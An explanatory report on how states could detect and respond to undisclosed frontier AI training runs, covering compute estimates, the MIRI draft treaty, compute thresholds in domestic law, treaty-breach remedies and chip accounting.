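# Verifying Undisclosed Frontier AI Training Runs and Responding Together to Ambiguous Violations

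## Training runs, secrecy and the state of international agreement

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or substantially improves one. The largest runs use tens of thousands of specialised chips for months and produce frontier models, which are general-purpose systems at least as capable as the best existing ones. Some researchers and a few legislators want states to limit runs of that size, or at least to report them to one another. As in arms control, a party to such an agreement could cheat in secret. The other parties would then have to detect the activity, decide whether it breaks the agreement, and act together on evidence that is seldom conclusive. No binding international limit on training was in force in late November 2026, so the literature on this problem in AI deals mostly with proposals and prototypes, and the closest practical experience comes from weapons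 treaties.

### How developers make a frontier model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, used to predict what comes next in a text. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a program feeds the model text, compares each prediction with the token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Each adjustment combines results from all the chips running the training, so the chips have to exchange data continually. Developers therefore prefer to put them in one building or on one campus, with very fast links between them.

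A pretrained model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Post-training covers whatever the developer does next. Commonly, the model first trains on worked examples of good answers. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer's software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a person, another model, or a mechanical check such as whether a piece of code runs. For some years reinforcement learning added little to the cost of training, but its share has grown with models that reason at length before they answer. Much of its computing goes into generating the attempts. This is inference, the running of a model to produce outputs, and from outside it looks a good deal like serving customers.

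Both stages use the same kind of hardware. Analysts usually measure computing power against the H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022. Nvidia has since sold faster chips and other firms make competing ones, so analysts convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. The data centre supplies the chips with electricity and removes their heat, which at this scale requires heavy industrial equipment.

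### Why rules fasten on compute

A government worried about frontier models would ideally regulate what the models can do, but that is hard to check. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, many properties of a model are difficult to verify even for its own developer, and techniques for examining a model's inner workings cannot yet prove much to an outsider.

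The board focuses instead on computing power, or compute, for five reasons. Frontier training needs a great deal of it, and the amount has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. The compute sits in large data centres, which are easier to watch than data or algorithms. Nobody can copy a chip like a file, so suppliers can withhold chips. Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed. Finally, chip production is concentrated, with TSMC of Taiwan making about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips.

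Some of these reasons will last longer than others. The chip industry is concentrated now, but China is trying to build its own supply. Only large sites are easy to see, and the board concedes that a developer can avoid location-based checks by renting capacity in another jurisdiction. A more general weakness is that compute measures what went into a model and is a poor guide to what the model can do. Better algorithms achieve the same ability with fewer operations, so a limit on compute loosens as methods improve unless somebody revises it. Limits are still usually based on compute because an outsider can at least estimate it.

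### The arithmetic of a hidden run

The size of a run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP. A developer can work this out from the design of the model. For pretraining, a common approximation is six operations per parameter per token, so that a model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of text takes about 10^26 FLOP. Outsiders rarely know either number and have to start from the hardware:

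total FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the maximum number of operations a chip can perform per second. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak that goes into useful training work. It is well below one because chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and some break.

Now take an invented case. A state belongs to an agreement that limits training, and the other members suspect it of hiding 20,000 H100-equivalents. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. At 40 percent utilisation the hidden chips perform

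20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^18 FLOP per second,

which comes to about 7 × 10^23 a day. The time they need for runs of various sizes follows by division. Since utilisation is a guess, the table gives a worse and a better value beside it.

| Size of run (FLOP) | At 30% utilisation | At 40% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1.9 days | 1.4 days | 1.2 days |
| 10^25 | 19 days | 14 days | 12 days |
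| 10^26 | 193 days | 145 days | 116 days |
| 5 × 10^26 | 2.6 years | 2.0 years | 1.6 years |

The last row is for comparison with the frontier. Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks the size of training runs, and as of September 2025 its largest published estimate for any model was 5 × 10^26.

Other assumptions could change these figures more than utilisation does. An 8-bit number format roughly doubles the chip's peak speed and would halve every entry if utilisation held up. A state could also start from a model whose parameters are publicly available to download, and use all its hidden compute for post-training. Officials can therefore use the table to estimate how much computing the chips could do in a given time, but not how capable the resulting model would be.

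At about 1.4 kW per chip, including each chip's share of the server, network and cooling, the installation draws about 28 MW. That is about the average power use of 23,000 American homes.

The invented state would pass 10^24 FLOP within two days, long before anyone could raise a question about it, but it would have to keep a run secret for two years to match Epoch's largest estimate. If the rest of the world kept doubling its runs every six months, the largest open run would grow sixteenfold in that time, and the hidden model would be far out of date when it was finished. Under an agreement that works, however, open runs stop growing, so a slow hidden run gains on everyone who complied. The better other states comply, the more a state with this modest amount of compute can gain by cheating.

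### Undisclosed, covert, prohibited

Whether the invented state has done anything wrong depends on the differences between undisclosed, covert and prohibited runs, which people often blur. A run is undisclosed when its owner has not reported it to other states, whether or not any rule required a report. Many innocent commercial runs are undisclosed today. A covert run is an undisclosed run that its owner actively hides, for example by buying chips through front companies or installing them in a building that looks like a warehouse. A prohibited run is one that an agreement forbids, typically because of its size. It need not be secret, since a state could announce it openly.

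A run can therefore be secret without being illegal. A defence ministry may conceal a run well within the permitted size simply because it does not want rivals to know where its computers are. But if the agreement requires a declaration (a formal report of chips, data centres or training runs), failing to make one is a procedural violation, however harmless the activity. Training above the permitted size is a substantive violation. Suppose the invented state used its 20,000 undeclared chips only to run finished models for its civil service. It would have broken only the duty to declare, but foreign analysts looking at the roof of the building could not tell whether it was training models.

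The purpose of verification is to tell such cases apart. The UN board defines the word broadly, as "the ability of a party to attest to the actions of another party". Arms control uses a narrower definition, in which monitoring is gathering information and verification is judging from that information whether a party complies.

The response to an adverse judgement depends on the kind of arrangement the states have made. In collective security, all members promise to act together against any member that breaks the common rules. An alliance, by contrast, is directed against an outside enemy identified in advance. An AI agreement that included both the United States and China would have to be a collective security arrangement, and either country might be an enforcer one year and the suspect the next.

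### What governments had agreed by late November 2026

Formal talks on AI between China and the United States are recent. In May 2026, around the time of President Trump's state visit, Beijing confirmed that the two countries would hold a dialogue on AI governance (*China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, South China Morning Post, 2026). The first round took place in September during their regular trade consultations, according to a commerce ministry statement (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, Global Times, 2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose main business was tariffs, led it.

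When Xi Jinping visited the White House later that month, the US and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue about the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, and the White House said that both leaders had agreed to the term (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In these statements the term means AI in general, although researchers normally use it only for systems far beyond human ability.

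*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent set out the aims of the dialogue in a New York speech on 10 November. The two sides want to prevent misunderstandings, exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and alert each other directly to serious incidents. A direct line would help somewhat in the invented case, since the accusers would know whom to contact. But the incidents under discussion are of a different kind, and a secret training run that goes according to plan may not count as an incident. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express, considers uncontrollable AI agents and misuse by non-state or cyber actors the most practical subjects to start with.

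Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. It is doubtful how firm this agreement is. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks mentions it. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites China's state news agency Xinhua, which reported only that Xi said the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". The Chinese foreign ministry's account also mentions no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's Czech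 report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The same report recalls that Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 to keep decisions on the use of nuclear weapons in human hands. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Even as Bessent describes it, the understanding covers only the use of finished systems in war and does not restrict training.

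Trump's remarks give little help in predicting where this leads. Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) reports that after Shenzhen he spoke of "joint guardrails" and said that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations", but not ones that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". VOA also quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", which would presumably include a verification regime with foreign inspectors. The two governments set 27 November for the next round of the dialogue, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. On 24 November, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposed that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Release duties were then still only a commentator's proposal, and duties during training are further off.

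Domestic commitments do not fill the gap. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* assesses it from the perspective of someone who negotiated agreements for CFIUS, the committee that examines foreign investment in the United States for security risks. By law, the terms that CFIUS imposes on companies must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord says only that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. It uses "will" only near the end, where they promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding.

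China has binding rules on AI, and some of them cover training. Zhao explains that regulators may inspect training data and algorithms, but the duties apply to companies that offer a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. The rules would seem not to apply to a model that a state agency trained for itself and never offered to the public. Under a newer Chinese framework, developers should validate safety during training, but this is only guidance.

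The strictest compute rules in this record are US export controls, which are unilateral. The Straits Times reports that on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power. These controls restrict who may obtain chips but do not limit what their owners may train. They also affect how Beijing interprets proposals for restraint. If a safety measure also preserves the American lead, Zhao expects Beijing to judge it partly by its competitive consequences.

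The incident channel, the dialogue, the Shenzhen understanding and the accord do not require any state or company to declare chips, data centres or training runs to another country. They also do not cap the size of a run or give foreign inspectors the right to enter a building. A real state that hid 20,000 H100-equivalents in November 2026 might have broken American export law by acquiring them, but training on them would not have violated any of these arrangements.

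## Writing the rule: when an undisclosed run is a violation

Whether a hidden run violates an agreement depends on what the members promised. Suppose the invented state puts its 20,000 H100-equivalents in a disguised building and trains one model on them for sixty days at 40 percent utilisation, using about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Negotiators can choose between several kinds of rule, and only some of them would make this run a violation.

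### One hidden run under four rules

Where no rule exists, an undisclosed run may threaten other states, but it is not a violation. Those states can spy on the run, cut off the supply of chips or speed up their own work, but they cannot hold the state responsible to a promise it never made. There is still no rule, and secrecy is normal. In October 2026, for instance, OpenAI published mathematics from a model it had not released.

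Under a duty to declare, the violation is the failure to report, so the state could have trained exactly the same model lawfully by reporting it. A cap on size applies whether or not the run is declared. If the cap is 10^25 FLOP, the run is four times the limit and would be a violation even if announced. If the cap is 10^26 FLOP, the run is lawful even if the state hides it, and would remain so for another 85 days. Under a ban on obstruction, the violation is disguising the building or turning inspectors away, regardless of what the chips were used for.

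The rules also differ in what accusers must prove, which matters a lot when their evidence consists of satellite images and shipping records.

| Rule | Verdict on the hidden run | What accusers must show |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | No violation | Nothing |
| Duty to declare | Procedural violation | A run of reportable size took place and the state did not declare it |
| Cap at 10^25 FLOP | Substantive violation | The chips were training, and the total passed the cap |
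| Cap at 10^26 FLOP | No violation yet | Nothing |
| Ban on obstruction | Procedural violation | The state disguised the site or refused a check |

Only the cap deals directly with the danger, but it is the hardest rule to enforce because accusers have to estimate the total operations and show that the chips were not simply serving users. Procedural violations are easier to prove but reveal less about what the state was doing. Drafters therefore tend to combine the rules.

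### A cap with prior approval: the MIRI draft

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, fear that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, four members of MIRI's Technical Governance Team (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafted a full treaty to prevent this, with commentary on the articles. They propose halting progress toward superintelligence, for decades if necessary, while keeping existing models in use. They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

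The draft prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need prior approval and are monitored, and runs below 10^22 FLOP are unrestricted. Post-training has a lower cap of 10^23 FLOP, and in the draft it includes any further training of a model that predates the agreement. As of mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download the parameters of many of them. A treaty cannot stop people from using those models, but it might stop them from making large modifications.

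The cap of 10^24 operations is slightly below the 3 × 10^24 used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025. Scher and colleagues set the cap low as a precaution and to leave room for better algorithms. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for setting limits below the current maximum, since it required the naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships. The draft also counts an operation in an 8-bit format as a full operation, so the invented state could not halve its total on paper by changing formats.

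Before a run in the monitored range begins, the state sends the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's technical agency, a report containing all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The agency's staff examine the data under supervision and can reject the run if the state gives them too little access. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. Both must then approve in writing, and either can refuse or demand changes. During training, the agency may ask for checkpoints (saved copies of the unfinished model) and can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. It may also grant exceptions, even above the cap, for work it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

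A rule on hardware supports the rules on training. Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents must be housed in a declared facility, and each state has 120 days to submit a register of its clusters. Sixteen H100s working in an 8-bit format at 50 percent utilisation would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone who respects the hardware limit would therefore find it hard to break the cap.

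An Executive Council governs the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It decides by consensus, and each member can veto the technical agency's decisions. The council appoints the agency's Director-General, who can change the thresholds immediately when delay would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. When one state raises a concern about another, the other state has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. If the council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions.

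Because the council decides by consensus, the hypothetical state could apparently block the finding against itself if it were China or the United States. The draft offsets this in part by having both countries run their own verification, with access to everything the technical agency knows, so the accuser would still be informed if the council were blocked. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a sister text published online for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a council of 15, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members. That council decides by majority, so no great power could veto a finding alone, though this would presumably make the great powers less willing to join. The sister text is also easier on developers, because a run in the monitored range may go ahead if the agency has not responded within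 30 days.

Under the MIRI draft, the invented run breaks several provisions. It is forty times over the cap, the state did not report it, and the chips were outside a declared facility. The draft also presumes that unauthorised development beyond the training limits aims at superintelligence, so the parties need not argue about motive. This presumption applies only after somebody has established that the run exceeded the limits, so it does not make the run itself easier to prove.

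### A ban on undeclared runs

An article in War on the Rocks, an American online magazine on defence and strategy, examined a much weaker bargain in August 2026. Its reference case is a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China declare in advance every run above an agreed number of operations on covered chips, and forbid any such run unless its owner has declared it and accepted monitoring. The article does not specify the number and sets no upper limit, so a state may train as large a model as it likes if the other side knows about it.

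Laws in both countries would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records of what their chips do. A joint secretariat would receive a narrow selection of these records and compare them with chip inventories. If it found a discrepancy, it could ask for managed access, meaning inspection under limits that protect unrelated secrets. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be.

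This rule largely removes the distinction between procedural and substantive violations. The invented state's run would have been lawful if declared, so the only offence is the failure to declare it. Accusers would still have to show that the run passed the threshold, but not that the model was dangerous, and the accused state could not defend itself by saying that the model was harmless.

Two rivals might accept even this agreement because it warns each of what the other is doing. According to the article, the bargain is plausible if both expect to go on developing AI, neither believes that a small lead will last, and both care more about avoiding an emergency effort to catch up than about concealment. If a large enough lead brings a lasting and decisive advantage, the leader has no reason to give warning, and only the rival that is behind wants the agreement. The article assumes that a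 common interest exists and does not try to prove it.

The test ban talks of 1963 offer a historical comparison. Seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so the negotiators had to settle how many inspections each side would allow. Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. AI negotiators could likewise leave out what they cannot verify by setting the threshold high enough that the rule covers only runs in large, visible data centres. They could check compliance with that rule, but it would permit every run below the threshold.

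An agreement could begin with a duty to declare training runs and add a cap later, if trust or alarm grew enough. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty describes a staged path in which the United States and China would notify each other of major training runs well before they negotiated verifiable limits.

### Thresholds in domestic law

Some laws already set compute thresholds, at higher levels than MIRI proposes. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set theirs at 10^26. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), both states also identify large developers by the same revenue threshold, $500 million a year.

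| Threshold (FLOP) | Source of the rule | Effect above the threshold | Time for 20,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Scher and colleagues (proposal) | Prior approval and monitoring | 21 minutes |
| 10^23 | Scher and colleagues (proposal) | Prohibition of post-training | 3.5 hours |
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues (proposal) | Prohibition of training | 1.4 days |
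| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Notification to the Commission | 14 days |
| 10^26 | California and New York | Safety and transparency duties | 145 days |

None of the three laws caps the size of a run. In New York, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, so a model kept inside the company does not trigger the report. Another duty, which applies to large developers, is more relevant to hidden models. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), they must regularly submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and current guidance sets quarterly deadlines.

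The fines would not deter a determined developer. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) lists maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The invented state's chips would cost about $625 million at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, roughly $500,000 for 16 H100s. Illinois will add independent audits from the start of 2027, and these may matter more than the size of a fine.

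The European duty comes closest to a cross-border declaration, because American and Chinese companies that put a large model on the European market must notify a foreign authority. But they report as sellers, so a government that trained a model for its own use would have nothing to report. The AI Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. New York's exclusion is narrower. According to Mondaq, the definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful federal government activity, which limits the risks developers must address but does not exempt military models as a class. Still, the duties on large developers would hardly reach a defence ministry, because it has no annual revenue in the commercial sense.

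### Runs that fit the rules badly

A developer can keep each run under a limit but exceed it in total by fine-tuning the same model repeatedly. The MIRI draft caps each post-training run at 10^23 FLOP but does not define when several runs count as one. Ten runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP would total nine times the cap, and the invented state could finish them in about 31 hours. Each run would need approval, so inspectors would notice such a series in a declared facility. If the state carried out the runs secretly, lawyers could argue over whether it had broken the cap or only the duty to report.

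New York's rule handles this case better. It counts the operations used in the original training and in any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or material modification that the developer later applies. A treaty could copy this, but officials would then need a record of which earlier models each model was built from. They would also have to decide who is responsible for the original operations when one developer trains a model and another downloads it and continues training it.

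Much of the computation in reinforcement learning is inference, in which the model generates attempts at tasks that are then used to adjust its parameters. The MIRI draft includes reinforcement learning in its definition of a training run, which suggests that the whole process counts. But a state could generate the attempts in one data centre, declare that work as ordinary inference, and send the results to another site that adjusts the parameters. If generation took 80 percent of the operations, counting only those at the second site would miss most of the run. A careful rule would state that generating attempts for training is part of training, wherever it happens.

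Companies can be used for the same kind of evasion. The invented state could divide its chips among ten firms, each of which performs a tenth of the operations on one shared model and reports nothing because its share is below the threshold. War on the Rocks treats this as a problem of accounting and attribution, separate from finding a secret cluster, since investigators may know about all ten firms without knowing that they are working together. In the MIRI draft, chips that are "networked to perform workloads together" count as one cluster even when they are far apart, and states may not split up clusters to evade the limit. Scher and colleagues also want each state to answer for its part when, for example, a company in one country employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third. A sensible rule would add up all the operations that went into a model, though this again depends on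 records that a cheat would not keep.

Military runs are politically the most awkward. An exemption on the European pattern would let the invented state put its chips under the defence ministry and declare nothing. The MIRI draft has no general military exemption, since its limits apply to the state and every entity in its jurisdiction. Governments would resist this even if they had no wish to cheat. As War on the Rocks points out, one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, and a monitor who checks it may learn how fast the country can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are. A compromise might let the state keep the purpose of a military run secret but require it to declare the chips and the total number of operations. Rivals would learn something about its military capacity, but exempting the chips as well would leave very little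 of the rule.

Algorithmic progress loosens a fixed cap quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability have fallen by a factor of three each year. Researchers call the amount that the older methods would have needed effective compute. If a cap stays fixed and the trend continues, then

effective compute permitted after t years = cap × 3^t

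After two years, a lawful run at the cap of 10^24 FLOP would match a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP with the old methods, three times what DeepSeek-V3 took. In less than six years it would match Epoch AI's largest estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. To hold ability constant, the treaty would have to lower the cap to about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP after two years, and the hardware limit from 16 H100-equivalents to fewer than two.

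The factor of three is a historical average, and progress might slow under a treaty that stopped large experiments. Progress also comes in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought a 7.2-fold saving, or nearly two years of average progress. Scher and colleagues therefore propose restricting research on better training methods as well, although they call restricting research "normally a bad idea". They would also have the technical agency test permitted models to check whether the thresholds still make sense. Better training methods weaken a duty to declare too, because runs of a given ability gradually fall below the reporting threshold and the other side loses its warning. Whoever lowers a threshold must also decide whether the old or new number applies to a run already under way, or a lawful run may become a violation halfway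 through.

### Material breach

Once accusers have established a violation, the law of treaties, codified in the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, limits what they may do to the treaty in response. The United States has never ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law. Article 60 allows states to suspend or terminate a treaty in response to a material breach, which it defines as either a repudiation of the treaty that the convention does not permit or "the violation of a provision essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose". The second test depends on how important the provision is, and lawyers disagree about whether a trivial violation of an essential provision is enough. A run at forty times the cap would surely qualify, but one late update to a chip register probably would not, even in a treaty that depends on registers.

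The consequences depend on the number of parties. In a treaty between two states, the injured state may suspend or terminate it in whole or in part. In a treaty with many members, the others may do so by unanimous agreement, and a state that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any innocent party may also suspend its own obligations if the treaty is one in which a breach "radically changes the position of every party", as is usually said of disarmament treaties. A cap on training would probably fall under this last rule, because a secret run by one member changes what every other member gives up by staying under the cap.

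Suspension is a rather poor remedy. It frees the innocent states to train large models, which the agreement was meant to prevent, and does nothing to stop the hidden run. It is also slow, because Article 65 requires a state to notify the others of what it intends to do and, except in cases of special urgency, give them at least three months to object. If any state objects, the parties must seek a settlement through negotiation or other peaceful means. In ninety days the invented state's chips can perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, sixty times MIRI's cap. Even the five days that the MIRI draft allows for an explanation are enough for three runs of the maximum size.

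Article 60 does not displace whatever the treaty itself provides for a breach, so drafters can improve on it by naming the essential provisions, setting shorter deadlines and choosing responses that keep the limits in force for everyone else. Under Article 45, a state that knows the facts and acquiesces, through its conduct, in the treaty staying in force may lose the right to invoke the breach. Members that overlook a neighbour's missing declarations for years, perhaps to avoid a dispute, could therefore weaken their own case.

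A state might try to withdraw by arguing that better algorithms have fundamentally changed the circumstances. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows withdrawal on that ground only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations still to be performed. Negotiators who write a procedure for adjusting thresholds have plainly foreseen that algorithms will improve, so the argument would be weak for ordinary progress. It would be somewhat stronger for a wholly new way of building AI that hardly needs special chips.

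### Refusing access as a violation in itself

If access is only a means of gathering evidence, a guilty state benefits from refusing it. Its accusers are left with only suspicions, and the state faces milder consequences than it would if the violation were discovered. Making refusal itself a violation removes much of this advantage. It also gives the other members something they can prove, because a refusal is visible to them even when they can't tell from outside what the chips are computing.

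The International Law Commission, which prepared the Vienna Convention, considered a similar idea. An early text gave refusal to submit to required arbitration or judicial settlement as an example of material breach. A United Nations record of the debates shows that one member had no objection to the example, but it does not appear in the final Article 60. A state that refuses inspectors would thus commit a material breach only if access is essential to the treaty's purpose, and drafters would do well to state that it is.

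SALT II, the 1979 American-Soviet treaty on strategic weapons, shows how much depends on a rule's wording. During test flights, missiles send back technical data, called telemetry, which each side used to check the other's compliance. According to *Verification*, a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, a common understanding to the treaty let each side encrypt its telemetry except where this impeded verification. The text did not clearly define which encryption was forbidden. In January 1984, President Reagan included Soviet encryption in a list of alleged treaty violations that he sent to Congress, although the United States had never ratified SALT II and the understanding had no force in international law.

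The MIRI draft shares part of this weakness. It forbids "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification", which clearly covers a data centre built to look like a warehouse. It is less clear whether this covers an ordinary windowless building, or a cooling system that happens to give off little visible heat. A list of forbidden measures would help if it were open-ended, since a closed list would encourage states to find a method not on it.

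An innocent state may also have good reasons to refuse access. The building might house a military command system or a company's most valuable process, and a rival could demand access mainly to learn about them. If every refusal counted as proof of a forbidden run, such a state would have to choose between giving up its secrets and being punished for something it had not done. The rule can avoid this by treating refusal as a separate procedural violation with lighter consequences, and by accepting another form of access that would show whether a forbidden run took place. The consequences should grow if the state rejects every alternative, because otherwise a guilty state could accept the lighter penalty and continue training.

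The simplest charge against the invented state would be keeping undeclared chips, rather than the run or the refusal. Under the MIRI draft, keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a declared facility is a violation even if nobody ever switches them on. The accusers would have to prove only that the 20,000 chips exist and that the state left them off its register.

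## Accounting for the chips

To show that the invented state keeps 20,000 undeclared chips, its accusers can search for the building or work out from records that chips are missing. Most proposals start with the records. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose monitoring both chips and data centres but expect chips to be the more reliable target. Secret data centres may be hard to detect, and as distributed training methods improve, a training run can be split across many small sites. Many data centres also never train AI. Chips come from very few factories and cost enough that sellers and customs offices usually keep track of them.

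### The balance

An accounting system would begin with a count of every AI chip in the country on a fixed day. From then on, chip factories would report their output, and buyer and seller would both record each sale. Inspectors would visit data centres to confirm that the chips are at their recorded locations, and install cameras to check that none are removed. Scher and colleagues would also have inspectors accompany every major transfer. Under their plan, governments could buy broken chips and certify their destruction, so that nobody repairs them for use at an unmonitored site.

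At the end of each period, officials compare the books with a new count:

opening stock + production + imports − exports − scrapped − counted stock = unaccounted for

A positive result means that inspectors found fewer chips than the books say the state should have.

The equation comes from nuclear material accounting. Plants that process uranium or plutonium under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) draw up the same balance and call the difference "material unaccounted for". It is rarely zero, because operators weigh and sample powders and liquids, some of which stick in the pipes. A large reprocessing plant may handle eight tonnes of plutonium a year. A 1 percent measurement error is then 80 kg, ten times the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb. Inspectors therefore also use cameras and seals.

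Chips should be easier to account for because they are separate items with serial numbers, like a reactor's fuel assemblies, and a careful inspector can count them exactly. Errors in a chip balance come mainly from missing or false records. These errors are not random the way weighing errors are, so a standard deviation here only reflects how far off officials think their figures may be.

Suppose the invented state has a stock of a million H100-equivalents, and the accusers' estimate of the balance has a standard deviation of 3 percent, or 30,000 chips. A gap of 20,000 chips is then two-thirds of a standard deviation. If the state were hiding nothing, error alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four. If the standard deviation were 0.5 percent, or 5,000 chips, the same gap would be four standard deviations, and error alone would produce one at least that large about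 one time in 30,000.

Officials also have to decide how large a gap should raise an alarm. The last column of the table assumes they accept a false alarm for one in twenty sets of honestly kept records.

| Error in the balance | In chips | 20,000 missing chips, in standard deviations | Chance that the gap raises the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 30,000 | 0.7 | 16% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 2 | 64% |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 4 | 99% |

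For a 95 percent chance of noticing the hidden chips, the error would have to be about 0.6 percent or less.

A state could instead remove 2,000 chips a year for ten years, keeping each year's loss well within the measurement error. Officials can counter this by adding up the yearly balances. Each year's closing count is the next year's opening stock, so a mistake in it cancels out in the sum, while the missing chips accumulate. Mistakes in the production and trade figures do not cancel, and false scrap records would defeat the method. If 5 percent of a million chips failed each year, the state would scrap 50,000 and could falsely list 20,000 working chips among them.

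This kind of accounting has already drawn attention to Megaspeed, a cloud provider based in Singapore. Bloomberg's reporters found that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the missing 50,000 are equivalent to roughly 111,000 H100s. American prosecutors are investigating whether they went to China, and Megaspeed maintains that it complies with export law. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none did. Investigators can use such a gap to decide where to ask questions, but it doesn't prove diversion, because the chips may be in a warehouse.

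Inspectors can also make the opposite mistake and count chips that are not there. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US House of Representatives cites a 2024 investigation by The Information into smuggling. It reported that smugglers prepared for inspections by copying the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and sticking them on other machines. Inspectors therefore need to check the identity of the chip itself rather than rely on a label.

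### Finding chips sold before the agreement

The initial count is the weakest part of the accounting. If officials miss a chip then, it will never show up as missing later, because it was never recorded. The IAEA faced this problem in South Africa, which joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 after years of enriching uranium without inspection. Inspectors had to reconstruct the past output of its enrichment plant from old operating records.

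Scher and colleagues describe how officials might account for chips after years of unrecorded sales. National authorities would look for chips held by companies and individuals. Other members would then check that the authorities had not missed any and, above all, that the government was not hiding chips of its own.

The authorities would compare owners' reported clusters against several years of sales records from chipmakers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Foreign inspectors would check samples of the same records. Scher and colleagues expect even classified government programmes to have bought their chips through a traceable channel at some point. This is plausible for a state that depends on imports, but less so for one that makes its own chips or buys from smugglers.

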